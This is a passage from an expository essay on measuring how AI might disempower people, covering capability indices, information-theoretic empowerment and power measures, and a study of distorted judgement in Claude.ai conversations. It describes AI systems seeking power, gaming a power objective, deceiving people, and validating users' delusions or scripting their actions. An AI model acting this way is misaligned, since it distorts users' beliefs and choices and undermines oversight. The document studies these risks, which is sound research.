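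Finally, a capability index can show that a person has lost an ability even as her income rises. An index with separate entries for income and unaided ability would record both the bookkeeper's gain and her loss. The final figure may not reflect the loss, depending on how the index combines its entries.

### What the Human Development Index would miss

The best-known index inspired by the capability approach is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It covers three dimensions:

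- health, measured by life expectancy at birth
- education, measured by the years of schooling that adults have had and that children starting school can expect
- standard of living, measured by national income per person

UNDP scores each dimension from 0 to 1 and takes the geometric mean of the three scores, which is the cube root of their product. It uses the logarithm of income, so an extra $1,000 raises the score less in a rich country than in a poor one.

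A country with a life expectancy of 80 years, where adults have had 12 years of schooling, children can expect 16, and income per person is $40,000, would have a Human Development Index (HDI) of 0.890. If AI raised income by 25%, to $50,000, the HDI would rise to 0.901. If half the adults also lost the ability to follow a contract or check a calculation without AI, the HDI would stay at 0.901, because it counts the years people spend at school but doesn't measure what they can do afterwards. It also wouldn't fall if the country's parliament lost all real influence.

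Economic growth can mask even losses that the HDI does cover. In the same country, life expectancy could fall by about two years while income rose by 25%, and the HDI would not change.

UNDP's 2025 Human Development Report, *A matter of choice*, is about AI. Its foreword warns that progress in the Human Development Index (HDI) has flatlined, without a clear recovery from the pandemic and later crises. According to GIPI's *Human development progress slows to a 35-year low* (2025), UNDP projected the smallest rise in the index since 1990, excluding the crisis years of 2020 and 2021. The slowdown began with the pandemic, so it likely has causes other than AI and is not evidence that AI has done harm.

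UNDP holds that AI can either enhance or subvert people's agency, depending on the choices people make. It rejects the idea that people merely perform tasks and can be replaced by machines, and hopes that the differences between people and machines will let them complement each other. One of its examples, quoted by Coyote Communications (2025), is recommender algorithms. People can use online information to promote their own agency, but there is far more of it than anyone could read, so they need algorithms to filter it. These algorithms therefore also determine which information people see.

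The report's evidence from its global survey mostly concerns adoption and expectations. About 20% of respondents already used AI. Half thought their jobs could be automated, according to SweDev's *Development news*, yet 60% expected AI to affect their jobs positively. These answers do not show what respondents had become able or unable to do. IISD's *Human Development Report 2025 Shows AI’s Potential to Reignite Development* lists embedding human agency in AI, from design to deployment, among the report's main recommendations. But the HDI has no indicator of agency, so UNDP could not use its ranking to tell whether a country had followed this advice.

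### A disempowerment score from agriculture

Researchers who study women farmers already calculate a disempowerment score. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) developed the project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI) to find out whether development projects that aim to empower women succeed. Malapit, Quisumbing and colleagues (2019), in *Development of the project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI)*, explain that the index concentrates on agency because women can have resources and good outcomes, such as adequate nutrition, and still be extremely disempowered. People who worry about a rich society run by AI have the same concern.

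The index has ten indicators, grouped by three types of agency:

- **Intrinsic agency**, a person's inner sense of power: autonomy in using income, belief in her own abilities, and rejection of violence against wives
- **Instrumental agency**, the power to pursue her goals: input into decisions about her livelihood, ownership of land and other assets, access to financial services, control over income, a manageable workload, and visits to important places
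- **Collective agency**, the power to act with others: active membership of a group

To combine them, researchers use a method that Alkire and the economist James Foster devised for measuring poverty. It has five steps.

1. Set a threshold for each indicator. For example, a woman's workload is adequate if she did less than 10.5 hours of paid and unpaid work in the previous 24 hours.
2. Give each person a 1 for every indicator on which she falls short and a 0 for every other.
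3. Multiply each result by the indicator's weight, which is 1/10, and add them up. Someone who is inadequate on four indicators has a disempowerment score of 0.4.
4. Apply a second cut-off to the person as a whole. She counts as empowered if she is adequate on at least 80% of the indicators, and as disempowered if she is inadequate on more than two.
5. Calculate H, the share of people who are disempowered, and A, the average score among those people. The disempowerment index, M0, is H × A.

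Five people might have the following results.

| Person | Inadequate indicators | Score | Disempowered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 0.2 | no |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | no |

Three of the five are disempowered, so H is 0.6. Their average score, A, is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.4. The index is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Multiplying by A makes the index sensitive to how badly off people are. If the first person became inadequate on a sixth indicator, H would stay at 0.6 but M0 would rise to 0.26. The method also stops gains from cancelling losses as they do in the HDI. A woman who already owns enough land to pass the threshold gets no credit for owning more, so new fields cannot make up for losing control over her income.

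An analyst can also work out how much each indicator contributes to the index. If all three disempowered people lack control over their income, that indicator adds 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, a quarter of the total. Since the indicator has only a tenth of the weight, the analyst knows that lack of control over income is a particular problem for this group.

Malapit and colleagues tried a draft version, with 12 indicators and a 75% cut-off, on data from five projects in Bangladesh, Burkina Faso and Mali. Of the women, 84% were disempowered, and these women were inadequate on an average of 51% of the indicators, which gives an index of 0.43. The men's index was 0.24. The figures describe only the people in the projects' surveys, not whole countries.

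### An illustrative index for AI

An index of disempowerment by AI could follow the same design. The ten indicators below are only an illustration, and nobody has tested them.

| Type of agency | Indicator | A person is adequate if she... |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Motive | uses or avoids AI mainly because she wants to |
| Intrinsic | Reasons | can explain in her own terms an important choice she made with AI advice |
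| Instrumental | Unaided work | can do a standard task from her job with the AI tool switched off |
| Instrumental | Checking | catches at least eight of ten planted errors |
| Instrumental | Say at work | has some input into how her workplace uses AI, or could if she wanted |
| Instrumental | Exit | could change or give up her AI tool without losing her livelihood |
| Instrumental | Security | could support herself for six months if AI replaced her |
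| Instrumental | Appeal | can get a person to reconsider an automated decision about her |
| Instrumental | Public rules | can find and understand the rules for a tax or benefit that affects her |
| Collective | Joint influence | is active in a group that can affect how an employer or public body uses AI |

Some of these could borrow pro-WEAI's questions. *User Guide on the Project-level Women’s Empowerment in Agriculture Index (Pro-WEAI)* (Seymour, Ferguson and colleagues, 2023) describes how interviewers measure autonomy in using income. They tell a respondent about three people and ask whether she is like each of them. The first spends her income as someone else tells her to, the second as her family or community expects, and the third as she thinks best. Yes answers score −2, −1 and +3 respectively, and a total of at least 1 counts as adequate autonomy. An interviewer could tell similar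 stories about people who use AI because their manager insists, because everyone else does, or because they find it useful.

The bookkeeper would fail the indicators for unaided work and checking. If she passed the other eight, her score would be 0.2 and she would count as empowered. If she also could not give up the tool without losing her clients, her score would be 0.3 and she would count as disempowered.

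Her case points to a problem with using the method to measure a gradual process. A whole population could go from failing no indicators to failing two each, and M0 would stay at zero. If everyone then failed a third indicator, M0 would jump to 0.3. Researchers can detect the first losses by also publishing what IFPRI calls uncensored headcounts, the share of all people who are inadequate on each indicator, whether or not they count as disempowered.

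### What adults can do without help

Official statistics already cover many functionings, including how long people live, whether they vote and how they spend their time. The main international source on skills is the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the latest round, held in 2022 and 2023, about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies took tests of literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving, which involves adjusting a solution as circumstances change. Respondents do the tasks on a tablet with an interviewer present and no AI assistant, so the results measure unaided ability.

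In most participating countries, literacy had stagnated or fallen since the first round a decade earlier, and only Finland and Denmark improved significantly. AI chatbots can hardly explain this, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the round was already under way. The scores are a useful baseline from just before most people began using such tools. But if literacy falls again in the next round, researchers will have to separate any effect of AI from a decline that began without it.

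The survey also leaves out what people can do with AI. The OECD could measure this by giving a random half of respondents an AI assistant. If their scores rose over successive rounds while the other half's fell, AI would be a plausible explanation for both changes, and the growing gap would indicate how dependent people had become.

### Trying the approach on AI tools

CARE, the framework that applies the capability approach to AI in reproductive health, has undergone a small user test. In *Girl, I'm so Serious*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with the goal of reproductive freedom and work backwards to the capabilities it requires, such as being able to make an informed decision about contraception. They then examine how much a tool helps people gain those capabilities, given their circumstances.

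In an early version of the work, the researchers put 34 questions to each of nine tools, including general AI assistants, search features and older chatbots built for reproductive health. About half of the tools' citations led to websites with endings such as .gov or .edu, which the researchers used as a rough sign of reliability. The older chatbots cited no specific sources, and 45.5% of their answers were irrelevant, redirected the user or misunderstood the question. These results describe what the tools offer, but a reliable source adds to a person's capabilities only if she can understand it.

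A later version therefore involved 12 participants. Each researched one question, such as whether birth control causes depression, using Google Search, ChatGPT and a contraception chatbot called Layla's Got You. The same feature often helped some participants and hindered others. Google's list of separate sources gave one participant a sense of control, while another found it too much to take in. One participant trusted ChatGPT's confident answers though she knew she shouldn't, while another, more sceptical of AI, wanted to check its sources. An average rating may show no change if half of a tool's users gain an ability and the other half lose one.

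This was a pilot study, not a validation. The participants were highly educated, the study was centred on the United States, and each session lasted about an hour. Zhong and colleagues did not follow up with participants to see whether, for instance, they obtained the contraception they wanted. Researchers can use CARE to organise what they observe, but it does not yet produce a score that another team could reproduce.

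### Inferring what people could have done

Researchers can observe functionings (what people do and are), but they usually have to infer capabilities (what people are able to do and be). Turnout figures, for example, do not show who was able to vote. Similarly, if two translators use AI for every job, records of their work would look the same even if one could work without it but prefers not to, while the other has forgotten how.

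One way to tell them apart is to ask whether they could work without AI if they wished, the kind of question Alsop and Heinsohn recommend. Pro-WEAI already counts a woman who takes no part in a decision as adequate if she feels she could take part to at least a medium extent. Malapit and colleagues report that women in Ghana privately wanted more input but not sole responsibility, in case something went wrong. Answers to such questions are only as good as people's knowledge of their own opportunities, a weakness shared by survey questions about feeling in control.

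A test is more reliable. Researchers could switch off both translators' tools for a week and see which of them can still translate. But a capability also depends on circumstances outside the person. The first translator may pass and still be unable to earn a living without AI, because no client will wait for slower work, so researchers would also have to study the market for translation.

AI may also change what people mean by an ability. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, point out that technology can influence how people understand a capability, as social media has done with personal relationships. Suppose 95% of people say in both 2025 and 2035 that they can write a letter of complaint. If the 2035 group assumes that an AI system does the writing, the two figures measure different abilities. A survey can avoid this by specifying the conditions, for example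 by asking what people can write in 30 minutes without AI.

### Who chooses the list?

Nussbaum and Sen disagree about whether the capability approach needs a fixed list. Nussbaum proposes ten central capabilities, among them bodily health, practical reason (the ability to form and pursue one's own plan of life) and control over one's environment, including political participation. She argues that governments must secure a minimum level of each for every citizen. Without a list like this, it is hard to say what a government has failed to provide, or to exclude capabilities that nobody should want to expand, such as the ability to become a hitman (Ratti and Graves's example).

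Sen has declined to endorse a single list of capabilities. He thinks the right ones depend on the purpose of the exercise and that people should choose them through public discussion, because the choice belongs to them and not to a philosopher. Even Nussbaum's list leaves much open. Ratti and Graves note that the minimum levels are unclear, and when Zhong and colleagues used the list to assess tools in their early version, they selected four of the ten capabilities.

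There is a practical argument for fixing the list of capabilities early if it will be used to track losses to AI. If the public revised the list every few years, people who had stopped doing something for themselves might drop it, and the record of their loss would disappear. But a fixed list could preserve skills that people have good reason to abandon. Being unable to use a slide rule, for example, doesn't disempower anyone in an important sense. A statistical office could keep the original indicators for comparison, let the public add new ones, and publish results for both.

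The cut-offs are also a matter of judgement, and they affect the result. The figures for the five people in the example change as follows with the number of indicators on which a person must reach an adequate level.

| Adequate indicators required | H | A | M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Seymour and colleagues say that researchers originally chose the 80% cut-off after comparing all possible cut-offs on the data then available. They saw no theoretical reason to weight some indicators more heavily than others. They could have based the weights on local priorities, but then projects in different places would not have been comparable.

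Weighting every indicator equally is still a substantive choice, because it gives more total weight to the types of agency with more indicators. In pro-WEAI, instrumental agency has six indicators and collective agency has one. The illustrative index for AI is similarly unbalanced. If every union, party and residents' association lost its influence over AI, each member of the public would fail one indicator. Anyone who passed the other nine would still count as empowered, and if everyone did, M0 would be zero. Yet losing influence over the economy and the state is central to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. To detect this loss, the index would need more indicators of collective agency, or a rule that anyone who fails the existing one counts as disempowered.

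Defenders of capability indices can reply that every measure involves choices about weights. National income adds rice and legal advice together at their prices, which give more weight to the wants of people with more money. A count of decisive coalitions has to weight decisions by importance or count a purchase of stationery the same as a national budget. The weights and thresholds in pro-WEAI are public, so anyone who disagrees with them can recalculate the index with different ones. If disempowerment rises under every reasonable set of weights, that conclusion does not depend on which set is used.

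### Ten years between surveys

Capability surveys are also slow and expensive. Statistical agencies publish income figures every quarter, but the OECD took about a decade between rounds of its adult skills survey. At that pace, the next results would arrive in the early 2030s. AI use can change much faster, as it did in Anthropic's research and development in less than a year.

Other surveys can be faster. IFPRI designed pro-WEAI to detect changes over projects that typically last two to five years. A national office could interview a few thousand people annually with a short list of questions and give the long tests every third year. Employers could test unaided work and checking even more often, as Pistillo and colleagues propose for AI companies' reviewers. These frequent tests would cover fewer people and abilities, but they could show when a full survey was needed.

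Researchers can shorten the interval between surveys later, but they cannot go back and measure the abilities people had before they adopted AI. If a bookkeeper was never tested on checking accounts before she started using AI, for example, there is no earlier score to compare with her present one. Researchers can still collect that baseline in occupations that have not yet widely adopted AI.

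## Counting the goals a person can reach

Someone has to choose the entries in every capability index, and Sen and Nussbaum disagree about this step. Some AI researchers try to avoid the choice by counting how many goals a person could reach, without asking which goals are worth having. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the independent researcher Ram Potham, builds on Sen's approach in this way. It uses no list of fundamental capabilities, which Heitzig and Potham consider difficult to compile.

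### Two earlier measures

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a quantity that any animal or machine would do well to increase. They noticed that sugar helps a bacterium, and money helps a person, by giving them more options. They define empowerment as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what it later perceives, which is the largest amount of information its actions could send to its own senses. A person with eight buttons that reliably produce eight different results has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If two buttons do the same thing, she has 2.81 bits, and if the results have nothing to do with the buttons, she has none. The results don't have to be useful, so an animal that lives in total darkness gains empowerment if it can produce a flash and see it. Some evidence suggests that people care about this kind of influence. *Changing the Environment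 Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration, and performed better when their empowerment was high.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, defines a measure called POWER that takes the agent's preferences into account. POWER is the average value an agent could obtain from its present position across many possible sets of preferences, if it acted perfectly on each. Suppose an agent's preferences give each outcome a random value between 0 and 1. An agent that can pick the better of two outcomes gets 2/3 on average, and one that can pick the best of three gets 3/4, so more options mean more POWER. Turner and colleagues used the measure to study whether AI systems would seek power, but an analyst could also apply it to people.

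Empowerment can be high even when a person cannot get anything she wants. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) describe a person with four possible goals and three turns. With one interface, she can flip one of seven switches or do nothing on each turn, but no switch affects her goals. She can produce 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, which gives her 9 bits of empowerment. With the other interface, the switches don't work, but she can reach any goal she chooses. Only 13 histories are possible, because she can reach one of four goals on one of three turns or reach none, so she has 3.70 bits. An AI system built to maximise her empowerment would give her the first interface.

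### From one goal to a person's power

Heitzig and Potham start with one person and one goal. The person's capability for that goal, C, ranges from 0 if she has no chance of reaching it to 1 if she has already reached it. In between, C depends only on what is likely to happen if she pursues the goal, and it rises when her prospects at the next step improve. Several formulas meet these conditions. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest, which is the probability that she reaches the goal, reduced for delay. If each month of delay reduces C by 5%, an 80% chance of finding a new flat next month gives a C of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If she would have to wait three months for the same chance, C is 0.69.

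They then combine her capabilities for all possible goals into her individual power, I, which they measure in bits:

I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all possible goals)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham prove that the formula must have this form if it meets certain conditions, of which the main ones are:

- Every goal counts alike, whatever it is.
- More capability for any goal means more power.
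- A goal that she cannot reach adds nothing.
- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases her power.
- Delaying all her goals equally does not change which of two situations gives her more power.
- If her life has two unrelated parts, her total power is the sum of her power in each.

The condition about shifting capability is a preference for reliability, and it requires ζ to be greater than 1. Suppose ζ is 2, the value Heitzig and Potham suggest. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 2 × 1² = 2, or 1 bit. A person with four goals, each with a 50% chance of success, scores 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 0 bits, although the probabilities add up to 2 in both cases.

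A hypothetical tenant can reach eight goals, such as changing jobs, moving house and appealing against an eviction, each with a capability of 0.9. Her power is log₂ (8 × 0.9²) = log₂ 6.48 = 2.70 bits, equivalent to reaching about six and a half goals for certain. Her employer, landlord and council then hand their decisions to AI systems. She can now reach only four of the goals, each with a capability of 0.7, so her power falls to log₂ (4 × 0.7²) = log₂ 1.96 = 0.97 bits, equivalent to reaching about two goals for certain. An analyst would see this loss even if her income had risen.

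These sums are slightly simplified. Heitzig and Potham require that a person's present situation already meets at least one possible goal. Including one such goal adds 1 to each sum, which raises the results to 2.90 and 1.57 bits and reduces the loss from about 1.7 bits to 1.3. The remaining examples leave this goal out.

### From one person to everyone

Helping one person reach her goals can get in the way of others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of simulated environments. Heitzig and Potham therefore combine everyone's individual power into an aggregate, P:

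P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

The formula follows from a similar set of conditions. Everyone counts alike, and P rises when anyone gains power or when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, as long as their positions don't reverse. Adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves P unchanged, because the measure is meant to track disempowerment. The parameter ξ (xi) can be any positive number, and a higher value gives more weight to the least powerful. The following example results are for two people, with ξ = 1.

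| First person (bits) | Second person (bits) | P |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.00 |

The first two rows have the same total of 6 bits, but the unequal pair has less than half the aggregate power. Giving the first person another 15 bits barely changes the aggregate while the second person has only one bit. In a sum of incomes, by contrast, a billionaire's gains could outweigh the losses of thousands of people.

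The formula also protects a person's last choice between two options, which is worth 1 bit. With ξ = 1, if a person loses her only bit, no gain by one other person who started with 1 bit can make up for it, but gains by two such people could. Protecting each person's last choice against the gains of a million such people would require a ξ of about 20. An analyst applying the measure to a country would therefore make a large moral judgement in choosing ξ.

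Comparing P across years would be difficult too, because P falls as the population grows. If everyone has 3 bits and ξ is 1, doubling the population lowers P by 1 bit, although nobody has lost anything. Averaging over people instead of summing would correct this, but the average would improve whenever an all-powerful person joined the population, which Heitzig and Potham wanted to rule out.

### A remote control without labels

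Both empowerment and POWER can overstate what people who lack knowledge can do. Suppose the remote control for the universe in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* has eight buttons, and each reliably produces a different outcome. The owner has 3 bits of empowerment whether or not she knows what the buttons do. Her POWER is also the same either way, because it is calculated as if she acts perfectly.

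Heitzig and Potham's measure uses a model of what she would really do. If the buttons have labels, she can get any of the eight outcomes for certain, so her power is log₂ (8 × 1²) = 3 bits. If they don't, she has to guess, and gets the outcome she wants one time in eight. Her power is then log₂ (8 × (1/8)²) = −3 bits, which is low enough to mean that the result depends entirely on chance.

An AI system that maximised the measure would therefore have a reason to label the buttons. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), strengthens this incentive by assuming that people expect the worst from any action the system has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic.

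The measure can also show when people have too many options. Suppose the remote control has labels, but its owner makes mistakes and is only about 20 times as likely to press the right button as any particular wrong one. With 19 buttons, she gets the outcome she wants 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 buttons, she succeeds only 17% of the time and has 1.5 bits, even though her empowerment would rise from 4.2 bits to 6.6.

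The model of human behaviour supplies what the capability approach calls personal conversion factors. This is an advantage over counting options, but it makes the result depend on the model's accuracy. If an analyst assumes that people find the right one of eight buttons 90% of the time, the measure gives them 2.70 bits, but if they actually find it half the time, the correct figure is 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that convenient but inaccurate models could lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

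### Tests in simulated worlds

Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as an objective for AI systems, and nobody has computed it for a real population. Their 2025 paper tested an earlier version in a small grid world with one simulated human behind a locked door. The robot was trained only to increase the human's power, without being given the human's destination. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a system can learn to help someone without being given her goal. The test provides little evidence about whether the measure would detect a loss of power in a society, where people's goals conflict and nobody has a complete list of possible actions.

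The 2026 paper contains no experiments, but announces a companion paper on estimating the measure at scale and validating it empirically. In the meantime, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have compared several measures in 1,000 simulated environments with 50 states each. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with individual power. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. The simulations made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal and there were no useless switches. An analyst who substituted empowerment for individual power could therefore easily pick the wrong policy.

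Researchers have made more progress measuring empowerment in machines than in people. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes empowerment as a general metric for evaluating and monitoring AI agents. Empowerment is harder to measure in people because a researcher can run a software agent thousands of times from the same starting point but cannot do this with a person.

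### A hundred phone backgrounds

Counting every goal alike means the analyst doesn't have to choose a list, but trivial goals then count as much as vital ones. Suppose the tenant's phone gains 100 new backgrounds when AI systems take over the decisions about her job and home. She can choose any of them with certainty, so her power is log₂ (1.96 + 100) = 6.67 bits, up from 2.70. The measure shows a large gain in power even though she has lost half her important options. An analyst would have to count each original goal more than 22 times as heavily as a background for the measure to show a loss.

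The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the goals, even when the person's situation is the same. If the tenant had the 100 backgrounds all along, and the analyst lists them next to her other goals, her power falls only from 6.73 bits to 6.67. If the analyst instead defines each goal as a combination, such as a new job together with a picture of a sunset, her power falls by the full 1.7 bits, because the two parts of her life are unrelated and their bits add up.

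Heitzig and Potham write that the set of goals could distort the measure, through error or manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others. One of their answers is to make every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a separate list. But someone still has to decide how detailed the model of the world should be. A model that distinguishes 100 phone backgrounds has many more states, and therefore more goals, than one that ignores them.

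They also suggest taking possible goals from the representations of human goals in language models, which would draw on data about people in general rather than any one person. Another variant would involve learning which goals a person is likely to have and giving those more weight. This would remove many goals that nobody holds, but how often people have a goal is a poor guide to its importance. For example, most people change their phone background more often than they fight an eviction, though the eviction matters more. Weighting by actual goals would also bring back the problem of adaptive preferences, since a tenant who had stopped hoping to move house would seem to have lost little by being unable to.

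The choice of goals matters even more when an AI system is trying to maximise the measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that such a system could game the choice. It might, for example, add backgrounds instead of restoring appeals. An analyst who only wants to track people's power can reduce this risk by fixing the goals before collecting data, but she then has to defend her selection, as the designers of a capability index do.

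### Goals that would come true anyway

C is the probability that a person's goal comes true if she pursues it, which may be no higher than the probability that it comes true if she does nothing. Suppose an AI system runs a town well. The streets are clean, the buses run on time, and six other things a resident might want happen, whatever she does. Her capability for each of the eight goals is 1, so she has 3 bits of power, as many as the owner of the remote control with labels, but she has only been lucky and lacks effective power.

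The 2025 version avoids this result if the goals are mutually exclusive, because then only one of them can come true. If clean streets with late buses and clean streets with punctual buses are separate goals, the resident gets the same one whatever she wants, and her power is 0 bits. The 2026 version allows goals to overlap, so an analyst using it has to check for goals that come true regardless of what the person wants.

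Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a way to do so using records of how people interact with a deployed AI system. Their method compares the share of sessions in which users achieve the goal they were pursuing with the share in which the outcome would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. The bigger the gap, the more the outcomes reveal about what users wanted. From these two shares, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate a minimum, in bits, for what they call goal revelation.

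With eight possible goals, of which each session satisfies one, the chance rate is 12.5%.

| Users achieve their goal in | Minimum goal revelation (bits) |
|---|---|
| 90% of sessions | 2.25 |
| 50% of sessions | 0.60 |
| 12.5% of sessions | 0 |

The well-run town would score zero, because the residents' success rate and the chance rate are both 100%. A company could track this score each month, and a steady fall would be a warning that its users were losing influence over what its system does.

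The figure does not show whether users get what they want. If someone swaps a system's two functions, so that each request produces the other result, the outcomes are just as informative about what users wanted, but no user gets it. The company therefore has to publish the success rate as well. It also has to know what each user was trying to do, which ordinary logs may not record. Goals missing from the company's list do not affect the figure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the figure only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its score would corrupt the score.

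### What it would take to measure a population

Researchers can calculate individual power exactly only in small models, and a country has millions of people who respond to one another. A statistical office could instead estimate some capabilities directly. It could choose goals such as correcting a wrong tax bill or switching banks, assign them at random to volunteers, and record how many succeed within a month. Repeating this every year would show whether people were finding these things harder. The volunteers might not try as hard as someone who really had a wrong tax bill, but if their effort stayed about the same from year to year, this would affect the trend in success rates less than the rates themselves.

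Even a good estimate would leave out some worries about AI. Goals that a person can reach only with an AI system's help count in full, unless the model includes a chance that the system fails, an option Heitzig and Potham suggest. P also measures only people's power. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI system could do research that raises people's power but raises its own more, because only the system understands some of the findings. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people are gaining power too. Kulveit and colleagues worry about people's relative influence, so for them it could be the start of a problem.

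Heitzig and Potham concede that a system maximising their measure might mislead people about how others will behave, if this helps those people reach more goals. For example, neighbours may be more willing to contribute to a shared project if each wrongly believes that all the others have already agreed. If the project then succeeds, everyone may be able to do more, and the deception would count as a gain in the neighbours' power. Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest penalising the system for the gap between what people believe about others and what those others do.

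## The case for measuring distorted judgement instead of lost ability

Neighbours who reach more goals because of a false belief have gained power by Heitzig and Potham's measure, but *Who's in Charge?* defines the false belief itself as a loss. In that study, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud ask whether a person sees her situation accurately, judges it by her own values and acts on those values.

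A patient who is free to choose among ten treatments gains little from that freedom if an AI system has convinced her that a useless one works. Measuring distorted judgement also spares analysts from drawing up a list of capabilities or goals, because they assess each person's judgement against that person's own values. And researchers can look for distorted judgement in conversations people are already having with AI, without waiting for the next survey.

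### A resident, a forest and an AI assistant

Sharma and colleagues illustrate their three conditions with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to believe that the site is degraded scrubland, when endangered species live there. Her beliefs about reality would be inaccurate. Or she might know about the species but adopt the view that economic needs should come first, under pressure she doesn't notice. Her value judgement would not be her own. Or she might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but ask the assistant to write her public comment because she is short of time. If the comment doesn't reflect her position, her action conflicts with her values.

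The definition is neutral in the planning dispute. An assistant would disempower her just as much by convincing her that ordinary scrubland was a precious forest. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting principles that people have to discover for themselves, so an assistant would also disempower her by replacing her values with supposedly better ones.

Sharma and colleagues call this disempowerment situational because it takes a person's circumstances as given. A prisoner has far fewer options than a millionaire, but either can understand their situation or be deceived about it. The researchers would like to measure every form of disempowerment, but they chose this one partly because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, which reveal little about the rest of a person's life.

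### Celestial navigation and GPS

The resident who submits the assistant's comment is still able to write her own, but the one she submits misrepresents her. Sharma and colleagues therefore say that situational disempowerment is about outcomes rather than capacities.

People can lose an ability without being disempowered. The example in the study is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. She still knows where she is and can go where she wants. If every lost skill counted as disempowerment, almost any useful invention would disempower people.

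Sharma and colleagues make a potentially broad exception for skills people need to see accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. The bookkeeper's drop from 25 accounts a week to 15 without her tool would not in itself count as disempowerment, but a decline in her ability to spot wrong entries could, because she needs that ability to know whether the accounts are right. Even navigation by the stars would matter to a sailor whose GPS showed a false position. An analyst who uses this definition therefore still has to find out which skills people need to check what AI tells them, and experiments on skill loss are relevant to that question.

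### Rating 1.5 million conversations

The study used 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of Anthropic, the AI company where Sharma and McCain worked. Since researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person really values, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They compare this with the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes what she knows about her illness, so the potential exists even if the doctor serves her well.

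To protect privacy, AI models rated the conversations and no researcher read them. A small model first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as requests for help with code, which left 110,233. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Three scales cover disempowerment potential:

- **Reality distortion** is severe if the AI confirms delusions or makes up facts.
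- **Value judgement distortion** is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI.
- **Action distortion** is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

The other four scales measure what the study calls amplifying factors: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it to get through the day, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. Conversations that scored higher on these factors usually had more disempowerment potential, though the factors themselves do not count as disempowerment.

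To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96%. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than the first, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level unless the person had chosen "severe". With only one labeller, the study also didn't measure how often two people would agree.

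### How common the patterns were

Anthropic's summary of the study gives the following approximate rates.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Action distortion was the rarest kind at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level, so which kind appears most common depends on the cut-off. Severe vulnerability was more common than any severe distortion, appearing in about one in 300 conversations.

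Even low rates can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. This assumes its rate matches Claude's, but they expect rates to vary substantially between companies because the models and users differ.

Moderate or severe potential was more common in conversations about personal subjects. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about society and culture or about health. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%.

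The AI usually distorted reality by agreeing with what the user already believed, such as that relatives or government agencies were persecuting her, and seldom invented something new. In conversations about values, it often passed judgement on people in the user's life, for example by calling a partner toxic. The most common form of action distortion was a complete script, such as a message to a romantic interest that the user could send word for word. Users typically asked for these responses and rarely pushed back.

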